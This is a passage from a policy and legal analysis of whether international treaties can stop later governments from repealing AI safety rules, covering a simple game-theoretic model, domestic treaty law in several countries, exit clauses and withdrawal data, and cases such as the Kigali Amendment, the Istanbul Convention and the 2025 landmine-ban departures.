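where *p* is its chance of losing office, *v* is the value it places on the rule surviving, and *s* is the sovereignty cost of the treaty.

Now let *g* be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, with *d* = 2 and *e* = 3:

| Successor's gain from repeal | Chance | Without a treaty | With a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 20% | Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule |
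| Between 2 and 5 | 30% | Repeals it | Keeps the rule |
| Above 5 | 50% | Repeals it | Repeals it and pays the exit cost |

The treaty raises the rule's chance of surviving under a hostile successor from 20% to 50%. If the government values the rule at *v* and has an even chance of losing office, signing is worth 0.5 × 0.3 × *v*, or 0.15*v*. It should sign if it values the sovereignty it gives up at less than that. A government that values the rule at 10 would give up sovereignty it values at up to 1.5.

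The treaty does not stop a successor whose gain from repeal exceeds 5. A president who gains 8 from repeal has a net gain of 6 without the treaty and 3 with it, and so repeals the rule either way. The exit cost would have to exceed 6 to stop that president.

A reader could also easily overrate the treaty from these numbers. Half of the hostile successors keep the rule, but two fifths of that half would have kept it without the treaty.

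Several findings on human rights fit the model. A treaty with no real enforcement has an *e* close to zero, so a government that wants to bind its successors has no reason to sign it. In an established democracy, domestic institutions already make it hard to abolish basic rights, so F(d) is close to 1 and a treaty can add little. But even an established democracy can easily repeal many AI safety rules, so a treaty has more room to help protect them.

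How much a treaty helps depends on how strongly later governments oppose the rule. Suppose half of all possible successors gain less than 2 from repeal and the other half gain more than 8. The average gain could still be 5, but this treaty would no longer prevent any repeal, because the mild opponents would have kept the rule anyway and the determined ones would repeal it despite the treaty. A treaty that is only moderately hard to leave is therefore most useful against a government that only mildly wants to repeal the rule, and least useful when the parties disagree strongly.

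The domestic cost of repeal, *d*, can change over time. *The Political Economy of (Lacking) Commitment to Green Policies* (Delfgaauw and Swank, 2025) argues that support for a future policy depends on how many people have already invested expecting it to last. AI companies that have paid for testing teams might likewise want to keep a rule that makes their competitors pay for them too. If a treaty delayed repeal until *d* had risen from 2 to 4, the rule would have a 40% chance of surviving even after the treaty ended.

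Giving up sovereignty over a rule is probably a greater drawback for AI than for basic rights. A rule that applies above a fixed amount of training computation might go out of date, unlike a ban on torture. If a government makes such a rule hard to repeal, later governments may also find it hard to correct.

### Treaties made to win elections

In the model above, the chance of losing office is fixed. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2020) lets the treaty affect the election, which can give a government a reason to sign an agreement that its opponents would break.

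An earlier version, Battaglini and Harstad (2016), sets out the argument using a pollution treaty. Complying is a small burden for a "green" party and a large one for a "brown" party, with the typical voter somewhere between them. The party in office negotiates a treaty with a penalty for breaking it. The winner of the next election then decides whether to comply or accept the penalty.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that complying costs the green party 2, the voter 5 and the brown party 8. With a penalty of 9, both parties would comply, so the treaty gives the voter no reason to prefer either. The same is true with a penalty of 1, because neither would comply.

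A penalty between these extremes turns compliance into an election issue. If the green party is in office, it chooses a penalty of 8, just low enough that the brown party would still break the treaty. The voter prefers the compliance cost of 5 to the penalty of 8, and so has a reason to re-elect the green party. If the brown party is in office, it chooses a penalty of 2, just high enough that the green party would comply. The voter now prefers the penalty to the cost of complying, and so has a reason to re-elect the brown party.

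Battaglini and Harstad call this a weak treaty, since it holds only if a party willing to comply wins. They show that politicians who value office highly enough will always sign a weak treaty, even where a strong treaty or none would be better for the country and its partners. They also find that the targets in these treaties are too high, because a government that expects its opponents to fall short raises the target to make up for it.

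The main example is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement. American negotiators had aimed to return emissions to their 1990 level. When Vice President Al Gore took charge, they accepted a cut to 7% below that level, although the Senate was unlikely to approve it. One senior official said that Gore, who was planning to run for president in 2000, expected climate policy to win votes. George W. Bush won that election, and his administration abandoned plans to ratify the agreement. In Australia, a conservative government signed the agreement but did not ratify it. The Labor government that followed ratified it in December 2007.

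These cases show that a treaty's fate can depend on an election, but they are weaker evidence that anyone designed a treaty to work that way. Gore may have wanted deeper cuts for their own sake and misjudged his chances of getting them approved. The theory also depends on voters caring about the treaty when they choose a government, which is far from certain for most international agreements.

AI safety could become that kind of issue, since most respondents to the September 2026 poll favored slowing AI development. A party that favors safety rules might gain from a treaty that its opponents have promised to leave, because the threat of withdrawal would give voters a reason to keep the party in power. If the party lost anyway, the rules would have little protection. A government trying to protect the rules would want the consequences of leaving to be serious enough that even its opponents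 would comply, although it would then have less to campaign on.

### Signing just before losing office

A government that has already lost an election can no longer use the treaty to win votes. Battaglini and Harstad find that when a government cannot affect its chances of staying in office, it has no reason to prefer a weak treaty. It should want a strong one or none. In the illustrative model, *p* is now 1, so signing is worth 0.3*v*, twice as much as when the government had an even chance of losing. Later governments will also bear most of the loss of sovereignty.

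However, a departing government may have time only to sign the treaty. This leaves *e* near zero, so the treaty adds almost nothing to the rule's chance of survival, however much the government values it. Bill Clinton signed the International Criminal Court's treaty on 31 December 2000, three weeks before he left office. In May 2002 the Bush administration told the United Nations that the United States did not intend to join.

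Other governments can also see the election result. They have little reason to offer concessions in return for American testing rules if the next president has promised to scrap those rules. They might still sign if the treaty helps them bind their own successors, but that would not make the United States comply.

A government that wants a treaty to protect its AI rules therefore has to start early enough to ratify it, probably while it still hopes to win the next election. It is also most tempted to use the treaty for its campaign at that point. Protection would be more likely if the government negotiated terms under which its main opponents would lose more by leaving than they expect to gain from repeal, and if it chose a rule that they dislike less. For example, a treaty requiring 30 days of testing, the most that Trump's June 2026 order asks for, would give a similar administration less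 reason to leave than one requiring 60.

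## How treaties enter domestic law and who can undo them

A ratified treaty restrains the next government at home only as far as domestic law allows. Much depends on whether domestic courts will apply the treaty and whether ministers can withdraw from it without the legislature's consent.

### From a promise to a rule that courts apply

A judge will use a treaty to stop a government from dropping a rule only if the treaty is part of domestic law and prevails over conflicting statutes. The treaty's wording must also be precise enough to apply to a particular case, and it must create rights or duties for people or companies, not only for states. Finally, someone with the right to sue must bring a case.

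Countries differ in how a treaty becomes part of domestic law. In a *monist* system, international and domestic law form a single legal order, so courts can apply a ratified treaty without a separate statute. In a *dualist* system, the legislature must first write the treaty's terms into domestic law. Ginsburg shows in *Locking in Democracy* that constitutions often mix the two. The Dutch constitution ranks treaties above statutes, but not customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. Germany ranks customary law above statutes but gives treaties the same rank as statutes.

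| Country | How a ratified treaty takes effect at home | If a later statute conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Directly | Courts apply the treaty |
| France | Directly | Courts apply the treaty |
| Germany | Through the statute that approves it | Courts apply the statute |
| United Kingdom | Only through a statute | Courts apply the statute |
| United States | Directly for some treaties, through a statute for the rest | Courts apply the statute |

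Dutch and French law seem to offer an AI safety rule the best protection, but they protect it better against a conflicting law than against repeal. Suppose the Netherlands has joined a treaty on testing frontier models. If its parliament passed a law forbidding the tests, a Dutch court could refuse to apply that law. If parliament instead repealed the statute that required the tests, the court would have no conflicting law to set aside. A judge could then order a company to hand over its model only if the treaty itself placed that duty on companies. A clause such as "each party shall require developers to submit their models" would not be enough, because it places the duty on the state.

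British courts can enforce almost nothing in a treaty that Parliament has not written into a statute. Parliament can also pass statutes that conflict with earlier treaties. An AI rule's legal protection within Britain would therefore come almost entirely from a British statute, whether or not a treaty also required the rule.

### Self-executing treaties in the United States

The US Constitution makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land", but American courts do not enforce all of them. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* explains that *self-executing* provisions have the force of domestic law without further action by Congress. Other provisions generally need a statute before courts will enforce them, and existing law continues to apply until Congress passes one.

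The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) shows why this distinction matters. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, argued that the authorities had never told him of his treaty right to contact his consulate. Mexico brought his case and others to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. In 2004 that court ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans and owed them a review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but the Texas courts refused.

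The Supreme Court sided with Texas, six to three. The justices accepted that the international court's ruling bound the United States internationally, but the United Nations Charter provides only that each member "undertakes to comply" with such rulings. The majority read this as a promise that Congress and the president would act later. It also held that Bush could not make the ruling domestic law himself, because turning this kind of treaty into domestic law is a job for Congress. Medellín asked for a delay so that Congress could pass a statute. The Court refused in August 2008, and Texas executed him that night. Both the majority and the dissent in the earlier case had recognized that an execution without the review would violate the country's treaty commitments.

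Clear wording could make parts of an AI treaty self-executing, but the Senate can approve a treaty on condition that it is not self-executing. Lower courts have concluded that provisions that spend public money or create crimes always need a statute. Congress would therefore have to pass one for a treaty that funded a testing agency or made developers liable to prison. Few multilateral treaties are self-executing.

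In the United States, a self-executing treaty has the same rank as a federal statute, and if the two conflict, courts apply whichever came later. An ordinary act of Congress can therefore override a treaty in domestic law, even though the treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Courts try to interpret statutes in ways that avoid such conflicts, so Congress has to make clear that it intends to override the treaty.

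Even so, a self-executing treaty could give an AI rule some protection that an executive order lacks. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting duties by order, but a new president could not lawfully do the same to a treaty's requirements while the treaty remained in force. A treaty might also weaken other rules, because self-executing treaties override state laws. One that set a uniform standard for developers, for example, could displace stricter parts of California's SB 53.

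### Who can take the United States out

A president who cannot override a treaty alone can try to leave it. The Constitution gives the Senate a vote on joining treaties but does not mention leaving them. In 1798, Congress declared that four treaties with France no longer bound the country. Presidents and Congress usually shared such decisions in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, presidents increasingly acted alone until this became the normal practice.

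The Supreme Court left the matter unsettled in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress had sued to stop President Carter from ending a defense treaty with Taiwan. The court ordered the case dismissed, but no majority agreed on why. Four justices considered it a political dispute that Congress and the president should resolve themselves. Lewis Powell thought the case premature, because the Senate had not formally opposed the withdrawal. William Brennan would have ruled for Carter, but only because the dispute involved the president's power to recognize foreign governments.

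Lower courts later used the four justices' reasoning to dismiss other challenges. In one, 32 members of Congress tried to stop George W. Bush from leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia. When courts decline to rule, the president's withdrawal goes ahead.

Executive agreements offer no more protection. A president can end any agreement he had the power to make alone. The Justice Department also argued in 2018 that Trump could leave the North American Free Trade Agreement, which both houses of Congress had approved, because no statute prevented it. Some legal scholars disagreed, but Trump replaced the agreement before anyone could test the argument in court.

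Congress has sometimes tried to control withdrawal by statute. When it authorized membership of the World Health Organization in 1948, it provided for one year's notice before leaving. Trump's first administration followed that requirement in 2020, and President Biden cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect. Another law required 120 days' notice to Congress before leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed surveillance flights. The Justice Department in Trump's first administration concluded that this requirement was unconstitutional and that withdrawal was for the president alone to decide.

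A December 2023 statute goes further by barring the president from withdrawing from the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding treaty, without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It also bars funding for an unauthorized withdrawal. No president has tested the ban. An administration that accepted the Justice Department's 2020 reasoning would consider it unconstitutional, and courts might again decline to rule. But challengers would have a stronger case than Goldwater did, because they could point to an explicit prohibition. Congress could include a similar clause in the statute implementing an AI treaty.

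President Trump's order to leave the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved in 1992, has reopened the argument over treaties that have no such clause. He gave the order on 7 January 2026 in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The memorandum covers more than 60 organizations and treaties, according to *Trump Orders U.S. Withdrawal from International Organizations and Treaties* (McBrien, 2026). An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site, notes that international law permits this exit on one year's notice, so the dispute is about American law. Jean Su of the Center for Biological Diversity argues in Global Government Forum's *President Trump withdraws US from UN climate treaty and 65 international bodies* that leaving requires the Senate's consent, just as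 joining did. That case is difficult to win because presidents have been withdrawing from treaties without the Senate's consent for a century.

### Countries where the legislature must agree

Courts in Britain and South Africa have been more willing to intervene. British ministers can normally make and leave treaties under the royal prerogative, powers they exercise in the Crown's name without a statute. In January 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Miller*, by eight votes to three, that ministers could not use these powers to begin leaving the European Union. A 1972 statute had made EU law a source of domestic law, so leaving would remove rights that people could enforce in British courts, and only Parliament could authorize that.

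The ruling did not delay Brexit. The prime minister, Theresa May, had already promised to give notice by the end of March 2017. Parliament quickly passed a short act giving her permission, and she sent the notice on 29 March.

*Miller* would probably not stop a British government from leaving an AI treaty. The judges left intact ministers' general power to withdraw from treaties, because most treaties do not change domestic law. If Parliament put a testing requirement in an ordinary statute, leaving the treaty would not remove it. Ministers could therefore leave the treaty first and ask Parliament to repeal the requirement later.

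In October 2016 South Africa's government gave notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court. The Democratic Alliance, an opposition party, challenged the decision, and in February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria ruled the notice unconstitutional. South Africa's constitution requires Parliament to approve most treaties before they bind the country, and the judges concluded that ministers also needed Parliament's approval before giving notice to leave. The government withdrew the notice in March 2017.

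South Africa's governing party had a comfortable majority and could have approved withdrawal from the International Criminal Court in Parliament. It introduced a bill but never passed it, and the country stayed in the court. In Britain, by contrast, most members of Parliament felt obliged to carry out the result of the Brexit referendum. A compulsory parliamentary vote makes leaving politically harder at home, but a determined government with a reliable majority will win it.

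### Do treaties outlast executive agreements?

If a US president can withdraw from either kind of agreement without Congress's approval, Senate approval may not make a commitment last longer. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway has argued that treaties are less reliable than agreements approved by both houses. Treaties often need a separate statute after ratification, which may never pass, and she thinks presidents can leave them more easily. The political scientist Lisa Martin has argued that treaties are more reliable, because winning two thirds of the Senate takes considerable political effort and a president who makes that effort shows other countries that the commitment is serious.

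Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared how long the two kinds of agreement last. The data cover 7,966 agreements that the United States signed between 1982 and 2012 and that appeared in the State Department's annual list of agreements in force. Only 5% were treaties. The study counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list, which about 20% did.

Nyarko used survival analysis to estimate how likely an agreement still in force is to end in a given year. The comparison accounted for the agreement's subject, the partner country, the president who signed it and that president's support in the Senate.

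Treaties lasted much longer than executive agreements. A typical treaty had an estimated 15% chance of ending within the study period, compared with 50% for a typical executive agreement. "Typical" here means a defense agreement with Mexico from Ronald Reagan's presidency, because those were the most common categories in the data.

Nyarko also tested Martin's explanation that treaties are credible because Senate approval is hard to win. If that is right, the gap in durability between treaties and executive agreements should be widest when the president has little support in the Senate. A treaty's risk of ending in a given year was then about 27% of an executive agreement's, compared with about 31% when the president had more support. The difference is in the direction Martin's theory predicts, but it is small, and Nyarko calls the evidence preliminary.

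The main objection, from Koremenos (2019) in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, is that Nyarko's method treats an agreement that expires on schedule like one that a government abandons. In a sample of 76 agreements involving the United States, Koremenos found that executive agreements were far more likely to have a planned end date. Many were food deals that governments renegotiated every few years as prices and harvests changed. The United States and Taiwan made four of them between 1957 and 1967. Each was short, but the cooperation lasted, and a similar series would look like several failures in Nyarko's data.

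The gap may also be partly a selection effect, since presidents may send the Senate the agreements they already expect to last. The study measures only whether an agreement stayed on the list, not whether the government complied with it, and its data stop in 2012, before Trump's withdrawals. The results give other countries some reason to take an AI treaty more seriously than an executive agreement, but they do not show that sending the same agreement to the Senate would make it last longer.

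### The Paris Agreement and the Kigali Amendment

President Obama joined the Paris Agreement by executive action in 2016, and his administration argued that existing statutes helped give him the authority to do so. Supporters of this route think it is available only when an agreement requires no change to domestic law. An agreement made this way leaves domestic rules in their existing legal form. The Paris Agreement also requires little of those rules, since countries must set emissions targets but are not obliged to meet them.

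Membership of the Paris Agreement did not stop the Trump administration from repealing Obama's main limits on carbon dioxide from power plants in June 2019, more than a year before the first US withdrawal from the agreement took effect. The limits had never applied, because the Supreme Court had blocked them since 2016.

Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump gave notice again in January 2025. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to Terms.Law's *International Withdrawal*. About two weeks later, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the vehicle emission limits that depended on it. The agency had proposed the repeal in July 2025, while the United States was still a member. The ordinary procedure for repealing a rule can explain the time between the proposal and the repeal, so the timing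 does not show that officials waited for the withdrawal.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 has fared much better. It added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that strongly warm the climate, to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Unlike Paris, it sets binding limits on how much of these gases each country may produce and consume. In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act as part of a large spending bill, which Trump signed. The act cuts US production and consumption of HFCs by 85% by 2036. The Senate approved the amendment itself in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor, and the United States ratified it the following month.

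The United States is still a party, and the statutory schedule remains in place. The January 2026 withdrawal list did not include the Montreal Protocol. However, in September 2025 the EPA proposed relaxing some related rules, with weaker limits and later deadlines for certain supermarket refrigeration systems, cold stores and other equipment. Those limits and deadlines are in an agency rule, while the 85% cut is in the statute.

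The obligation to other countries cannot explain why Congress passed the HFC law, because the United States did not ratify the amendment until 22 months later. The statute itself clearly mattered, because the EPA had earlier tried to restrict HFCs under the Clean Air Act and a federal appeals court struck down part of that rule in 2017. The recent attempt to relax the equipment limits also suggests that the statute matters. The same treaty and much the same industry support both sets of HFC rules, but only the agency's rule could be changed without Congress.

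A statute alone might not have protected the HFC limits. Clean energy tax credits were also in a statute, and Congress cut them back in July 2025. Companies that benefited from the credits lobbied to keep them, but the credits were expensive for the federal government. The HFC limits cost the government very little, and major companies that had to comply supported them. Honeywell and Chemours, for example, had invested in replacement gases and wanted a predictable national schedule. One of the law's main sponsors was a Republican senator from Louisiana, where factories make those gases.

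The Kigali Amendment probably helped to create that support. It gave manufacturers the prospect of a growing world market for the new gases, and from 2033 it bars members from trading HFCs with countries outside the agreement. Leaving would therefore threaten some American companies' exports. This effect is impossible to measure precisely, particularly because the Paris Agreement affects the whole economy, including powerful coal and oil interests, while Kigali affects a much smaller industry.

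The statute and the industry's support appear to explain most of the difference between the two outcomes. The treaty contributed mainly indirectly, by strengthening commercial interests. An AI agreement could work similarly if leading developers preferred a common testing rule to differing national ones and risked losing access to foreign markets if their own government left.

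## Withdrawal clauses and how often states leave

Once a government has overcome any obstacles at home, international law determines how soon it can leave a treaty. Most exit clauses let a member leave within about a year without giving a reason, but states rarely use them.

### The Vienna Convention's default rules

The Vienna Convention mostly leaves the terms of exit to the states that write each treaty. Under Article 54, a state may withdraw in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. A state that tries to leave without meeting these terms remains a party and may be in breach if it stops complying (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*).

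A departing state must meet its treaty obligations until its withdrawal takes effect, and it remains responsible afterwards for earlier breaches. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state revoke its notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, so a new government can cancel a departure that the previous one began. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state that withdraws must leave the whole treaty, not just one article. A government that objected to one AI testing rule might therefore have to give up parts of the treaty that it valued.

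Some treaties do not mention withdrawal. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot leave such a treaty on its own unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state relying on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

These exceptions are vague because the drafters disagreed over listing which kinds of treaty a state could leave, and settled on general wording. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, who was preparing drafts for the UN's International Law Commission, proposed lists that would have allowed exit from treaties on trade and technical cooperation, but not from treaties on peace and disarmament. An AI treaty with no exit clause could fit either list, since a limit on training resembles disarmament and a shared testing program resembles technical cooperation.

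North Korea tested the presumption in 1997 by announcing its withdrawal from the UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee said the drafters had omitted the clause deliberately, since they had put one in a companion protocol. It added that the rights belong to the people of a country, who keep them when the government changes. The UN Secretary-General concluded that North Korea needed the consent of every other party, and Denmark refused. In 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report under the treaty, apparently accepting that it was still a member. This settled the legal question, but North Koreans still did not have the treaty's rights in practice.

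Other states have left organizations whose founding treaties had no exit clause. The Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization (WHO) around 1950, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) recounts that they all returned within a few years and agreed to treat their absence as a pause in participation. The lack of an exit clause did not stop them from leaving, though it may have made returning easier.

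A state can also argue that circumstances have changed. Under Article 62, this works only if the change is fundamental and the parties did not foresee it. The original circumstances must also have been an essential basis for the state's consent, and the change must radically transform what the state still has to do under the treaty.

Hungary argued that changed circumstances allowed it to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. It abandoned its part of the work in 1989 and declared the treaty over in 1992, citing the fall of communism, the project's declining profitability and new environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that the treaty was still in force, partly because the political system had not been an essential basis for an agreement about energy, flooding and shipping. A change of government after an election is a smaller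 change than the fall of communism, so it will not justify ending a treaty on this ground either.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that Article 62 might apply if a country outside an AI treaty came close to overtaking its members. But negotiators would almost certainly have discussed that danger, so it would be hard to call it unforeseen.

### What exit clauses require

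Exit clauses differ mainly in how long they hold a government that has already decided to leave.

| Type of clause | Example | Longest lawful wait |
|---|---|---|
| Exit at any time, on notice | Istanbul Convention on violence against women | About four months |
| Exit for extraordinary events | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months |
| Minimum period of membership | Paris Agreement | Three years, then one year's notice |
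| Exit only at fixed intervals | Many International Labour Organization conventions | Ten years, then one year's notice |
| No exit by one side | US lease of Guantánamo Bay from Cuba | Until both sides agree, or the US leaves the base |

Arms control treaties commonly allow a state to withdraw only if extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests". The state must usually explain what those events are, but it decides for itself whether they qualify, so the clause is less strict than it looks. A president who had campaigned against AI rules could satisfy it with little more than a letter naming foreign competition as the extraordinary event.

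The labor conventions are harder to leave because a member may typically give notice only during one year in every ten. A government that takes office just after that year ends could serve two full terms without a lawful way out. But a hostile government in office during that year can leave as easily as it could leave any other treaty.

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied withdrawal terms in a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's treaty collection. Helfer reports that 60% had a withdrawal clause. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Most of the agreements were between two countries, so the figures are a less reliable guide to treaties with many members.

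Koremenos and Nau also found that negotiators adapt withdrawal terms to the problem a treaty addresses. According to Helfer, notice periods were longer in treaties that had to stop members from cheating one another. Treaties that addressed a "commitment problem", which includes a government's temptation to abandon its own policy later, had longer waiting periods before a member could withdraw. Negotiators trying to bind their own governments thus seem to rely more on delaying withdrawal than on prohibiting it.

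States negotiating a treaty have reasons not to make exit as hard as possible. Helfer argues that easy exit encourages more states to join and lets them promise more, because they can leave if the treaty turns out badly. If leaving is too difficult, some states will stay out and others may break the treaty when complying becomes burdensome. A government that wants to bind its successors still needs partners willing to accept the same terms.

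### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from treaties with three or more members between 1945 and 2004, with about one every ten days since 1975. States had ratified such treaties 32,021 times, so the risk that a given state would leave a given treaty was low.

In ten of the twelve five-year periods Helfer studied, withdrawals came to between 0.5% and 1.3% of all ratifications up to that point, or roughly 0.1% to 0.3% a year. At 0.2% a year, a state's treaty membership has less than a 1% chance of ending during a four-year government term. The rate stayed level or fell slightly over the last five decades of the data, even as the number of withdrawals grew.

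Helfer's count includes some withdrawals that were not reversals. For example, joining a revised labor convention can automatically end a state's membership in the old one. The count leaves out notices that governments took back and exits from treaties with no exit clause. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties made after 1945, or 3.5%, had lost a member through a withdrawal that Helfer counted.

These averages are a poor guide to how often states would leave an AI treaty, because they cover thousands of technical agreements that no political party has ever campaigned against. A treaty designed to constrain a hostile later government would have opponents from the start.

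Withdrawals from international organizations follow a similar pattern. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used news archives to find 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022. They included only organizations with a founding treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states. Writing for Good Authority, a political science website, they report that withdrawals occurred in 2% of "country-years" (one country observed for one year). Since most countries belong to dozens of organizations, the rate per membership is far lower. For example, a country that belonged to fifty organizations and left one every fifty years would give up 0.04% of its memberships a year.

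Governments threaten to leave international organizations much more often than they leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that, by some calculations, governments do not carry out about 90% of these threats. About half of the countries that leave an organization later return.

### Do changes of government lead to withdrawal?

Helfer's data are too imprecise to settle this question, or even to show which countries leave most often. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas looked for causes and found that countries were more likely to leave an organization when their preferences had moved away from those of other members or when their power was declining. Governments with populist leaders complained more but did not leave at a higher rate. Countries were also no more likely to leave organizations that had more authority over their members, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI treaty with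 strong enforcement.

A change of government is not among the main causes of withdrawal they identify. But an election can shift a country's preferences a long way in one day, so their measure of divergence may partly reflect changes of government. Their results suggest that a new government is most likely to leave when it disagrees with the other members as well as with its predecessor.

US membership of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, shows both patterns. President Reagan took the country out in the 1980s, and George W. Bush, also a Republican, brought it back in 2003 after the agency made reforms. Since then, membership has followed the party in power. The United States left under Trump in 2018, returned under Biden in 2023, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026.

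About two thirds of withdrawals from organizations were attempts to negotiate changes, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. A government that opposes AI safety rules might likewise threaten to leave a treaty to get them weakened. The other members could then accept a weaker rule to keep it in the treaty, and the original protection would be lost.

### Turkey and Latvia

The Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women, has one of the shorter notice periods. A withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month following three months' notice.

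Turkey was the first country to ratify the Istanbul Convention on violence against women, in 2012, after a vote in its parliament. On 20 March 2021, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who had been prime minister when Turkey ratified it, issued a decision to leave, with no parliamentary vote. The Council of Europe received the notice two days later, and Turkey's membership ended on 1 July.

Opponents of Turkey's withdrawal argued that the president could not undo alone what parliament had approved by law. Turkey's highest administrative court refused to suspend the decision, and in July 2022 it upheld it by three votes to two, more than a year after Turkey had left the treaty. Leaving ended outside monitoring and Turkey's obligation to other members, but its 2012 law on violence against women stayed in force. Repealing that law would have required a separate decision.

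Latvia came close to leaving even sooner after joining. Its parliament approved ratification in November 2023 and voted to withdraw in October 2025, with no election in between. According to Litvina (2026) in *Ko nākamā Saeima darīs ar Stambulas konvenciju?*, the opposition won the vote because the Union of Greens and Farmers, a governing coalition party, sided with it. President Edgars Rinkēvičs sent the law back a few days later, and parliament then postponed the matter until after the next election. About 10,000 people protested in Riga the following evening.

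The election of 3 October 2026 cooled the push to leave but did not settle the question. Edvards Smiltēns of the United List, which won, said that divisive issues could wait, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvia’s next parliament to revisit Istanbul Convention dispute* (2026). Via Baltica's *Latvia* (2026) reported on 19 October that the prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, had since suggested a consultative referendum. A constitutional lawyer quoted in Daily Baltic's *Next Saeima may shelve convention debate, but referendum needs constitutional change* (2026) said that this would require amending the constitution, and that the new parliament could leave the issue off its agenda. Latvia was still a party to the convention at that point.

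The president delayed Latvia's withdrawal by returning the law to parliament, which then decided to wait. The convention's notice period alone would not have kept Latvia in until the election. If the government had sent its notice in early November 2025, Latvia would have left by 1 March 2026, seven months before the vote.

### Five departures from the landmine ban

The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines lets a member leave on six months' notice if it gives a full explanation. No state gave notice until 2025, when five countries near Russia did so within two months of one another.

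| Country | Notice | Membership ended |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Russia's invasion of Ukraine was the main reason Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Russia had never joined the treaty and was using mines on a large scale. The defense ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving in a joint statement in March 2025, and Finland announced its plan to leave two weeks later. The decisions had wide support across parties. Finland's parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18 and Latvia's by 66 to 14.

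No state changed its mind during the six-month notice period, because the threat that had prompted the decision remained. The convention may even have encouraged states to leave early. A departing member that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war ends, so a country that fears invasion has to leave beforehand. Ukraine was already at war and could not use the withdrawal clause, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead, although the text does not provide for suspension.

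The ban did have one lasting effect. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply with it, and withdrawing did not restore them. An AI treaty could also have effects that outlast membership if states built testing agencies or dismantled equipment while they were members.

Parties that had supported the ban voted for these departures once a dangerous neighbor outside it made membership look risky, so a change of government was not the main cause. AI limits could lose support in the same way if a country outside the treaty seemed about to gain a military advantage, which is a risk for any AI treaty that leaves out a major power.

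### The American list of January 2026

The US withdrawals that Trump ordered on 7 January 2026 are closer to a new government rejecting its predecessors' commitments. They followed a review of US memberships that he had ordered in February 2025, two weeks after returning to office. The withdrawals covered 66 bodies, including 31 that belonged to the United Nations, according to The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper.

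The figure of 66 overstates how many treaty memberships the United States was leaving. By von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's definition, only six of the 66 were formal international organizations. Most of the others outside the UN were forums, coalitions, funds and programs. Some UN bodies on the list, such as the United Nations University, do not have states as members, so the United States could not formally leave them. It stayed in the UN itself, NATO and the World Bank, where it has the most influence.

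Even six withdrawals would be exceptional, since the United States had previously left 18 formal organizations and never more than two in a year. It belongs to about 90 such organizations, so one order would end roughly 7% of these memberships.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that one state's exit does not usually lead others to leave, but that others are more likely to go when a powerful member leaves. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight more countries left over the next five years. An AI treaty might constrain a small member's next government well enough until a large member left.

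### When delay can save a rule

A notice period can keep a state in an organization if the government that wants to leave loses power before the period ends. Biden could cancel Trump's first withdrawal from the WHO because Trump had given notice only in July 2020, four months before losing the election. In 2025 Trump ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect after the same one-year notice period, with three years of his term remaining.

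A one-year notice period protects a treaty only from a president who gives notice in the last year of a term, and a determined opponent will give notice in the first week. To outlast a full four-year term, a treaty needs a longer notice period or a minimum period of membership that begins shortly before the hostile government takes office. The Paris Agreement had such a minimum period, which kept the United States in until the day after the 2020 election. However, membership did not protect the power plant limits.

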